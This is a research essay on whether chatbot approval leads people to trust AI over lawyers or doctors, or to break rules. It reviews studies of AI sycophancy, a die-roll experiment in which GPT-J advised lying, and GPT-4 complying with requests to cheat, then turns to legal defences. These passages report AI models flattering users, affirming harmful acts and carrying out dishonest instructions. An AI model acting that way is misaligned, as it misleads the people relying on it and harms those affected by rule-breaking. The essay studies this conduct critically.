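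Luettgau and colleagues' result, which relies on people's own reports, shows that people act on chatbots' advice. It doesn't show that they prefer this advice to a human adviser's, because the study had no group that talked to one. People also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it.

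Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with other people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited a sample of 1,364 American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. One group was given no AI. The others had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep.

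Each week, people rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but did not spend less time with others.

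The preference seems to have come from feeling understood more than from greater certainty. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, which they tended to say understood them best. Those who chose the challenging version more often said it had given the most objective advice, so users don't necessarily mistake the most agreeable adviser for the most impartial one.

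Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues may be more relevant to false permission. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough than people who had used a neutral one (by 0.26 standard deviations). A tenant who feels that way may not go on to consult the lawyer. However, the researchers asked about conversations with friends, partners and relatives, and someone who has heard enough from a sister may still want a professional opinion.

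### Lawyers' answers and chatbots' answers

Schneiders and colleagues wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum, and got answers from ChatGPT and from lawyers who specialised in those areas. Each participant read one answer to each question, nine from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

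Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers rated ChatGPT's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 78 people rated them 7.08 and 6.82. Both differences are modest but statistically reliable. When the researchers told a third group of 50 who had written each answer, ChatGPT's advantage disappeared, but the group didn't prefer the lawyers either. The ratings were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, and the analysis supported there being no real difference.

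The ratings measure confidence, and people can be confident in a wrong answer. One tenant asked about a landlord who had promised that a dog was fine and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that the promise could be a waiver or a change to the contract, if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer called this "a hard argument to make" and added that if the lease allowed changes only in writing, a Supreme Court ruling supported that restriction. ChatGPT's answer was shorter and easier to read, but the lawyer explained where the argument might fail.

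In another case, the lawyer was more permissive than ChatGPT. The questioner wanted to build a metal fence that the council had rejected. ChatGPT advised going along with the council, but the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence that the law allowed.

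No participant in these experiments had to choose between two advisers who disagreed. The lawyers were unpaid, gave brief answers to strangers, and could not ask for the lease. A client who has met her lawyer several times may trust that lawyer much more or, like Dela Torre, much less.

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice have no lawyer to ask instead. In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of people said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice in future, and 58% said so for tenancy law. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems. It concludes that they rely on AI because its answers read like a lawyer's advice and reassure them. Other Reddit users then point out errors and overconfident claims, which gives some of these people a free, if unqualified, second opinion.

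General surveys show that trust in chatbots is no longer unusual, but they can't show whether people side with a chatbot or a human adviser when the two disagree. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that people already trust the models' information on health and legal matters. Regular users trust it more than others do, perhaps because use builds trust or because people who trust the models use them more. Trust was lower for advice on personal relationships, though 38% of people had at least some trust in it.

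### Doctors' answers and AI answers

In medicine, too, people can rate AI answers highly and still want a human doctor. PsyPost describes experiments in which lay people rated written answers to medical questions and said whether they would follow them. The participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. DHInsights, apparently reporting on the same research, says that experts and lay people tended to rate the AI answers as more complete and accurate, but still preferred to have a human doctor involved in their care.

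People strongly prefer doctors to AI when they imagine a difficult medical case. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people what they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working without AI, 26.7% chose a doctor who then used AI to confirm the diagnosis, and only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis reviewed by a doctor. These are stated preferences about an imagined illness, and a patient who can't get an appointment for three weeks may behave differently.

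Landrum and colleagues (2026) also found that people generally saw AI advice as competent but still considered licensed clinicians more credible. They add that people who are sceptical of medical authority may judge AI advice more favourably. This fits Joe Riley, who had distrusted specialists for decades before he used Perplexity. An average preference for doctors may not predict whom people like him trust.

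People sometimes trust a chatbot or a human adviser for qualities that don't show whether the advice is right, such as clear organisation or empathy. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), those who trusted AI mentioned its simple, well-organised answers and objective tone, while others missed human empathy and somebody who could be held accountable.

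Experiments with actors or imagined symptoms may overstate how much patients would trust a diagnostic chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes patients who talked to one such chatbot, AMIE, as part of their care at a primary care clinic. Their general trust in AI rose after the conversation and stayed higher after they had seen their doctor, but they rated the chatbot lower for trust than people in earlier simulations had.

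### Patients who bring AI's opinion to the doctor

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, found no sign that patients in China who use chatbots trust their doctors less. Lower trust might be expected if chatbots were replacing doctors as authorities. They interviewed 48 people who had asked AI about symptoms and surveyed another 546. Interviewees said they used it to judge how serious a problem was, prepare questions and understand what the doctor had told them. In the survey, people who thought highly of the AI's explanations were more likely to say that it helped them check and understand a diagnosis, and people who said it helped in this way reported somewhat more trust in doctors.

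The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that AI use raised trust. People who are generally trusting may rate both doctors and chatbots highly. The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, which leaves out anyone who had stopped going because of a chatbot. When people use AI to understand a diagnosis, its answers are usually consistent with what the doctor said.

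*When AI Disagrees* (2026) reports an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a doctor. Dr. Alex then offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026), people had more confidence in the doctor's recommendation when the assistant agreed. When it disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike.

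A doctor who disagrees with an AI can therefore lose some credibility, at least when the doctor is software and has invited the second opinion. A patient who brings a printout of an AI's advice to a human doctor has chosen the AI herself, and the doctor can examine her and explain why the advice is wrong. The experiment measured impressions of the doctor and did not track whether anyone then refused treatment.

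Few surveys ask people directly whether they have set aside a clinician's advice in favour of a chatbot's. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) comes close. It asked 1,044 Polish adults whether they had used AI before an appointment, told the doctor about it, or changed their health behaviour because of it. The question about behaviour doesn't separate people who dropped a treatment from those who, for example, booked an appointment sooner. Participants were also recruited through social media, so the survey can't give a rate for the population. A better survey would ask patients what the clinician recommended, what the chatbot answered, and which they followed.

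### People who treat Claude as an authority

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of authority projection in ordinary use. Software graded each conversation on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the user treats Claude as a tool or a peer. In a mild case, the user occasionally tells Claude that it is the expert on some subject. In a moderate case, the user regularly puts Claude's judgement above their own, and in a severe case, the user submits to Claude completely.

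According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases of users treating Claude as an authority occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, moderate cases in about 1 in 8,500, and mild cases in about 1 in 175. Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, which is odd if people slide gradually from respect into submission. In the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser.

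Signs that users had acted on distorted guidance were also more common where authority projection was stronger. The researchers first picked out conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance when Claude had confirmed a baseless suspicion or made a personal decision for the user. They then looked for signs that the distortion had taken effect, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". Of the four risk factors studied, authority projection and emotional attachment had the largest associations with these signs.

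This doesn't show that treating Claude as an authority makes people act. Someone in a crisis may both defer more and act more rashly. The two measures also come from the same transcript, so a user who writes a lot about herself gives the software more evidence of both.

The high ratings mentioned earlier, for conversations with the potential for distortion, came from a separate set of conversations that people had marked with a thumbs up or down. In that set, approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted someone else's, but stayed above average when they seemed to have taken on a false belief. This is what one would expect, because people who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to regret adopting it.

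The study covers one company's chatbot during one week of December 2025, and the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. Most people who act on a chatbot's answer presumably don't come back to report it. The software's judgements matched human ones to within one level more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so that is a lenient test. Severe cases are so rare that if the software wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 as severe, those errors would account for nearly 40% of the severe cases. The flagged conversations did include some errors, such as ones where users had made Claude call *them* "Master".

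The low rate of authority projection is weak evidence about false permission in general, because a user can believe a chatbot's wrong "yes" without showing signs of submission.

### When a chatbot's yes should outweigh an expert's no

Sometimes a person is right to believe a chatbot over an expert. But suppose a tenant thinks subletting is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Her lawyer, who is right 90% of the time whether an act is allowed or forbidden, says it is forbidden. The chatbot says it is allowed, but it says that about 95% of allowed acts and 60% of forbidden ones.

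Imagine 2,000 questions like hers, half about allowed acts and half about forbidden ones. The lawyer says no to 900 of the forbidden acts, and the chatbot approves 540 of those. The lawyer also wrongly says no to 100 of the allowed acts, and the chatbot approves 95 of those. So the two disagree in this way 635 times, and in 540 of them, or 85%, the act is forbidden. The same calculation in odds of forbidden to allowed is

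(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 5.7 to 1

The lawyer's no alone would have made it 90% likely that subletting was forbidden, and the chatbot's yes lowers that figure by only five points. A no from this chatbot would have been much stronger evidence, because it rejects only 5% of allowed acts. The odds that subletting was forbidden would have risen from 9:1 to 72:1.

A chatbot that approves fewer forbidden acts gives her a better reason to doubt the lawyer.

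| Forbidden acts the chatbot approves | Chance that the act is forbidden when the lawyer says no and the chatbot yes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 85% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 5% | 32% |

If the chatbot approved about 10% of forbidden acts, its yes and the lawyer's no would cancel out. With the stakes described earlier, the tenant should sublet only if the chance that it is allowed is above 90%. The chatbot's yes would raise the chance that high, despite the lawyer's no, only if it approved no more than about 1.2% of forbidden acts. She should be even stricter if she had to ask several times to get a yes, since the original chatbot would approve 99% of forbidden acts at least once in five independent attempts.

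Experts can be biased too. A lawyer may say no too often because a client who loses her flat after a wrong yes may sue, while one who gets a wrong no may never find out. Suppose the lawyer says no to 98% of forbidden acts but also to 40% of allowed ones. Her no is then much weaker evidence, and combined with a yes from the original chatbot, it leaves a 61% chance that the act is forbidden. With a yes from the chatbot that approves only 5% of forbidden acts, the chance falls to 11%, which is almost low enough for the tenant to go ahead. All these figures assume that the lawyer and the chatbot make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if badly drafted leases lead both to make errors.

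There is evidence that language models can do some professional work well. *Judge AI* (2026) tested language models with an experiment that researchers had earlier run on human judges and law students, based on a case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The models decided the case competently and wrote coherent opinions. GPT-4o behaved more like the students, who had followed precedent more closely than the judges and been less swayed by a sympathetic defendant. That trait would be useful in a chatbot listening to the tenant's money troubles. However, the model was judging a prepared case, not answering a user who wanted a particular result.

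Models also do well against informal human advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' advice on well-being above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness and warmth. But a systematic review that Ding and Wang cite found models only moderately accurate at deciding whether symptoms need medical care, though it covered older models than those people use now.

None of these comparisons reports how often a model approves acts the rules forbid, which is the figure the tenant needs. A model can approve forbidden acts often and still have high overall accuracy. If 90% of the questions people ask concern acts that are allowed, the chatbot in the example is right 89.5% of the time, nearly as often as the first lawyer, even though it approves 60% of forbidden acts. Conlon and Schwardmann found sycophancy in every model they compared, so it is reasonable to expect chatbots to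 lean towards yes until somebody measures this for questions like the tenant's.

The tenant would do better to ask the chatbot why subletting is allowed than to weigh one adviser's record against the other's. If it cites a clause in her lease or a section of a statute, she can read that passage and ask the lawyer whether it changes the advice. A lawyer who had overlooked the passage may well agree with the chatbot. Otherwise, the lawyer can explain why it doesn't apply.

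## Whether approval from a chatbot makes people more willing to break rules

In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, advice from GPT-5.5 did not produce a statistically significant change in average donations, but the donors didn't need anyone's approval. A chatbot's approval may have more influence on someone tempted to break a rule, such as a tenant who wants to sublet against her lease.

### Three routes from approval to conduct

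Most simply, a chatbot's approval can change what someone believes the rule is. If the chatbot convinces the tenant that her lease allows subletting, she can sublet without thinking she is breaking a rule. The duck hunters apparently didn't think they were breaking one either. This kind of approval should matter only when she is unsure of the rule, and showing her the clause should undo its effect. The chatbot's disapproval should have as much effect as its approval, because either can change what she believes.

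Approval can also serve as a justification. Research on cheating suggests that people want the gains but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat when they can justify it to themselves. A tenant who knows her lease forbids subletting may still feel better about doing it if a chatbot calls it reasonable. If approval works this way, it should affect people even when the rule is clear. Advice to obey should have little effect, since it doesn't help someone looking for an excuse. The adviser's expertise shouldn't matter much either.

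The last route is shared responsibility. If the tenant feels that the chatbot is partly to blame for her decision, she may feel less to blame herself. If so, people who think software can't be responsible for anything should respond less to a chatbot's advice than to a friend's, and telling them that the advice came from a chatbot should weaken its effect. Other people may also blame her less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, found that observers punished selfish choices less after selfish advice, whether it came from an AI or a person.

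A single answer from a chatbot can change what people believe about a rule, give them a justification for breaking it, and let them feel that they share the responsibility. If researchers tell everybody the rule beforehand, the answer can't do much to change beliefs about it, so any remaining effect probably comes from justification or shared responsibility.

### Lying about a private die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported was worth £0.50, from £0.50 for a 1 to £3 for a 6, though the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Everyone had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before continuing, so they knew they were supposed to report what they had rolled.

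Nobody can catch an individual liar in this experiment, because someone who reports a 6 may have rolled one. Lying shows up only in a group's average. Honest reports of a fair die average

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5

In a group of 200 honest people, chance would rarely move the average by more than about 0.24 in either direction. An average of 4 is therefore strong evidence that some people in the group reported a higher number than they rolled.

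The experiment had nine groups of about 200 people each. One group received no advice. Each of the others read a short text in which either a person or an AI model urged them to be honest or to lie. Half of these groups learned whether a person or an AI model had written the text, and the other half learned only that each was equally likely.

The researchers recruited 367 other people to write the human advice. Some could earn a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open language model, on these texts and had it write similar ones. They screened all the texts for clarity and used 20 of each type. Readers who didn't know the source guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

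The table shows the average report in each group that received advice. The group without advice averaged 3.98.

| Advice | AI, source hidden | AI, source disclosed | Person, source hidden | Person, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.00 | 4.07 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Lie | 4.59 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Three of the averages for disclosed sources come from the paper's regression coefficients, which determine them to within rounding.

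People lied even without advice, and advice to lie raised the average report by about 0.6 points, or 30 pence. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, although there was enough lying for it to reduce. It made no difference whether a person or GPT-J wrote the advice, or whether readers knew which had written it.

Most of the lying was modest. If everyone who lied had reported a 6 whatever they rolled, an average of 4.59 would mean that 44% of the group had done this and that 53% of all reports were sixes. Only 32% were, so many people must have raised their number by less, perhaps by reporting a 2 as a 4. One would expect this of people who want some extra money without feeling like cheats.

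The failure of advice to be honest also fits justification better than a changed belief, as do participants' answers to a questionnaire afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who knew the source of their advice rated inflating a report as more justifiable after advice to lie than after advice to be honest (41 compared with 28), and as more common (76 compared with 67). They accepted most of the responsibility themselves and assigned about as much to an AI adviser as to a human one. Across the groups with advice, people who considered inflated reports more justifiable or more common reported higher numbers, while people who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not.

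This is some evidence that justification explains the effect better than shared responsibility does, but participants answered these questions after reporting their number, so those who had lied had a reason to call lying justifiable. The ratings also explain only part of the effect. When the source was hidden, people who read GPT-J's advice to lie reported 0.59 points more than people who read its advice to be honest, and controlling for the ratings reduced this gap only to about 0.40.

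GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current chatbots. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), by the same team, found a similar pattern with an even older model, GPT-2. That experiment had 1,572 participants and paid pairs of people only if both reported the same number. Those who reported first averaged 4.99 after GPT-2 advised them to lie, and 4.22 both after it advised honesty and with no advice. In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) recalculated the main GPT-J results from the original data and confirmed their direction and size. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it isn't a new experiment. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a current chatbot.

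The result of a repeat with a current chatbot is hard to predict. The chatbot could write a more persuasive case for lying and answer the reader's doubts. It might also refuse, whereas GPT-J recommended lying because the researchers had trained it on texts that did. The experiment tested how people respond to such advice but did not measure how often a chatbot would give it.

Participants could gain a few pounds at most and ran no risk of exposure, while the tenant could lose her home. Leib and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who lie in this task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport and to miss work without a reason. The task is therefore a reasonable stand-in for minor rule-breaking that is hard to detect, but a weaker guide to subletting, which a landlord can discover from a name on a letterbox.

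### Delegating a dishonest task to an AI

People can have an AI carry out an act for them as well as advise them on it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with another die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

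| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could leave the details to the program. Someone who cheats with explicit rules has to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", whereas the dial lets them ask for profit without mentioning a false number. Results were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

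The dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a person who moved it by a single notch counted as a partial cheat. Still, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half chose the setting at the profit end. The high honesty of people who reported for themselves may be partly due to the researchers knowing what each of them had rolled, which tends to make people more honest than when the roll is private.

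Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. In a second task, people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

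Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that when the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Many human agents refused even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. Someone who wants a dishonest task done is therefore more likely to get it done by these models than by another person, even with the same instructions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

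These experiments tested delegation, and nobody in them received approval for anything. Participants had the machine tell the lie, whereas in the advice experiment they told it themselves after reading text that suggested it. The 15% figure is therefore not evidence that a chatbot's approval makes people dishonest. At most, it shows that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they want.

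People often ask a chatbot for advice and for help in the same conversation. The tenant might ask whether subletting is reasonable and then ask for a message to the landlord that "avoids awkward questions". If the chatbot describes her friend as a house guest, she has misled the landlord without thinking of the lie herself. This resembles the dial, although the experiments did not test such requests.

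### Approval after a quarrel

Justifications protect a person's self-image, which includes the feeling of being in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether an approving chatbot strengthens that feeling. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

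The models answered three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human answers to these affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The second set contained 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's action in 51% of these. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, some of them plain rule-breaking, such as adding a supervisor's signature to a piece of work and submitting it. The models affirmed the action in 47% of these.

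These percentages leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the act. For the harmful acts, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements. If it approved of 47% of those, it openly approved of about a tenth of all the statements. But the count misses answers that help with a plan without judging it, which users may also take as approval.

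The human side of the comparison is also open to criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect one community's norms and biases, though they report that the results held up when paid online raters judged the posts. The human approval rate for these posts was zero because the researchers selected only posts that the forum had condemned. A fair-minded judge who disagreed with the forum about a few of them would also have scored above zero, so 51% is not a pure measure of sycophancy. For the ordinary requests, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People writing for strangers may be blunter than the tenant's friends would be.

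The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom the forum had blamed for a quarrel, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Everyone rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair matters, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

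| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, but still statistically clear. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval. Approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

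As with the die rolls, believing that a human rather than an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference to people's judgements, although it led them to rate the reply as better and more trustworthy. Labelling an answer as AI-written may therefore lower people's opinion of it without weakening its influence on them.

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received a verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the design can't show how using the chatbot compares with not using AI. In the live chats, approval may have made people more sure of themselves, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that talked to no chatbot would have avoided that problem.

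The tenant's case is more worrying if approval makes people surer than they would otherwise be, because a chatbot could then push her into subletting when she would have decided against it. If most of the difference comes from disapproval, an approving chatbot merely fails to talk her out of something she was going to do anyway.

### Sycophantic advice that narrowed differences

Conlon and Schwardmann included that missing comparison in their experiment. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and updating a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to a chatbot for up to four minutes, or to talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Participants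 then made their final choice, which in most tasks affected how much they or others were paid.

If sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should widen the gap between those who lean towards a higher choice and those who lean towards a lower one. The researchers estimated

choice = α + β₀ × Up + β₁ × Chat × Up + β₂ × Chat × Down + error

Up and Down each equal 1 for people who lean that way and 0 for everyone else, and Chat equals 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. The effect of the chat on the gap is β₁ − β₂, which is positive if the two groups moved apart and negative if they moved closer together.

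The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. The effect on the gap was

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversations closed about a fifth of it. The two groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of these the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

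With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy removed most of the shift towards the other side but didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

This result is compatible with the one on quarrels. In both studies, people who received more approval ended up closer to their original inclination than people who received less. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether approving advice is worse than no advice.

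The researchers' chatbot may also be fairly typical. They sent the opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and compared the first replies. The standard chatbot was more sycophantic than about three quarters of those models, and the more sycophantic version exceeded all of them. So it is unlikely that the groups moved closer only because the researchers chose an unusually frank model. However, the comparison used the same 30 tasks, and a model may be more or less sycophantic on other subjects, such as a lease.

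### Whether people discount flattery

To explain these results, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be biased in their favour and correct for it. Suppose, as a simplified version, that a chatbot's message is the evidence it has plus a slant of size b towards the user's leaning. If the user expects a slant of size k and subtracts it, her remaining error is

b − k

If her expectation is right, the error is zero, and she learns whatever the chatbot knows despite the flattery. Two people with opposite leanings would then both move towards the same evidence. A chatbot that is more sycophantic than usual (b > k) would mislead them. An ordinary chatbot would also mislead a user who took it at face value (k = 0).

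Several findings fit this account. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, perhaps because they were more familiar with the slant. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so it passed on some useful information. The groups also moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot raised more facts. This evidence is indirect because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of facts.

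There is also some evidence against the idea that people discount a chatbot's approval as biased. Participants in the quarrel experiments often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and someone who thinks a chatbot is impartial has no bias to allow for. In one of the experiments, approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

Discounting also requires a good idea of how often the chatbot approves things it shouldn't. The chatbot in the earlier example said yes to 95% of allowed acts and 60% of forbidden ones. If the tenant thinks at first that subletting is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and she knows these rates, a yes should raise her estimate that it is allowed to

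0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

That is well below the 90% she needs to justify the risk. But if she believes the chatbot approves only 5% of forbidden acts, the same approval raises her confidence to 95%, and she sublets.

A person who fully discounts a chatbot's flattery avoids false beliefs but can still use its approval as an excuse. When Leib and colleagues told readers that an AI had written the advice, they also explained that it worked by predicting the next word, like the text suggestions on a phone. The advice to lie worked just as well as it did without the disclosure. Those readers had little reason to think the AI had any expertise in dice or honesty, so they were probably not following its advice for that reason.

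### How closely the tasks resemble rule-breaking

Almost none of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks involved a rule that participants might break. In one, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and in another they calculated a taxpayer's bill, but nobody had a chance to evade the tax. The nearest case was a game in which a player could hide information from someone who had to guess a number. Hiding it could mislead the other player, but the rules allowed it without penalty.

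The groups moved closer by similar amounts in moral and non-moral tasks, which suggests the result isn't limited to questions of fact. However, a moral choice within the rules is different from a forbidden act, because someone who sends nothing to a stranger may feel mean but doesn't need permission to do it. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas closer to people's identities, such as politics and conflicts between groups.

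The die-roll experiment included a clear rule and a reason to break it, but its advice came as a fixed text that readers hadn't asked for. Participants in the quarrel experiment had live conversations, but they were mostly judging something they had already done. None of these studies observed someone who asked a chatbot for permission, received it and then had to choose whether to break a rule when doing so would leave another person worse off.

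A chatbot that makes opinions less extreme could still lead some people to break rules. Suppose it had the same effect on tenants as it had in the 30 tasks. Tenants inclined to sublet would become a little less inclined, and those who meant to obey their leases would become a little more willing to break them. If the two groups were the same size, the average willingness to sublet would stay about the same, but some tenants who would have kept to the lease might sublet.

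## How courts, companies and other people treat "the chatbot said I could"

If a tenant lets someone move in because a chatbot said she could, and her landlord objects, how much the chatbot's answer helps her depends mostly on whose chatbot it was. She has a much better argument if the answer came from the assistant on his letting company's website, because he chose to have software answer tenants' questions. He had nothing to do with an answer from ChatGPT or Claude.

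### When the chatbot belongs to somebody else

The tenant's honest belief that she was allowed to act as she did gives her little protection under the lease, because someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever they believed. Her good faith may still affect the remedy, since courts in many countries can refuse to end a lease over a breach that the tenant has put right.

Beliefs matter more when the state wants to punish someone, but even then courts start from the rule that a mistake about the law is no excuse. Otherwise people would have a reason not to learn the law. Exceptions include offences that require proof that the accused knew of the legal duty. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns said he sincerely believed that wages were not taxable income. The US Supreme Court held that such a belief, even if unreasonable, could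 defeat a charge of wilfully breaking tax law. A chatbot's wrong answer could help a defendant like him by serving as evidence of what he believed. But many everyday regulations apply even to people who don't know them, as Idaho's wildlife agency told hunters.

German law is a little more lenient, as it excuses people who did not realise that an act was wrong, but only if they could not have avoided the mistake. Someone who asked a chatbot but did not read a free official booklet would struggle to show that the mistake was unavoidable.

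In the United States, a defendant can also cite "advice of counsel", usually as evidence that she lacked the intent the offence requires. She must have consulted a lawyer before acting, disclosed all the important facts, and followed the advice in good faith. Consulting a chatbot does not meet the first condition, and many users would fail the others too. A user who leaves out an awkward detail has not made full disclosure, and one who rewords her question until she gets a yes will struggle to show good faith.

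American tax law has a similar test for avoiding some penalties. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court required taxpayers to show that their adviser was a competent professional, that they had given the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they had relied on the advice in good faith. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court refused to excuse a taxpayer who had used tax-preparation software, because such software is only as good as the information entered into it. A chatbot also depends on the facts its user supplies, but it answers legal questions in its own words, so a taxpayer could at least argue that the mistake was the chatbot's.

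The defence closest to "the chatbot said I could" is officially induced error. The Supreme Court of Canada requires the accused to show that she made a mistake about the law, considered whether her act was legal, obtained reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official, and relied on it. American courts have a similar doctrine. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Ohio law gave the witnesses no such right, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court threw out convictions for doing what the state's own representatives had said was allowed.

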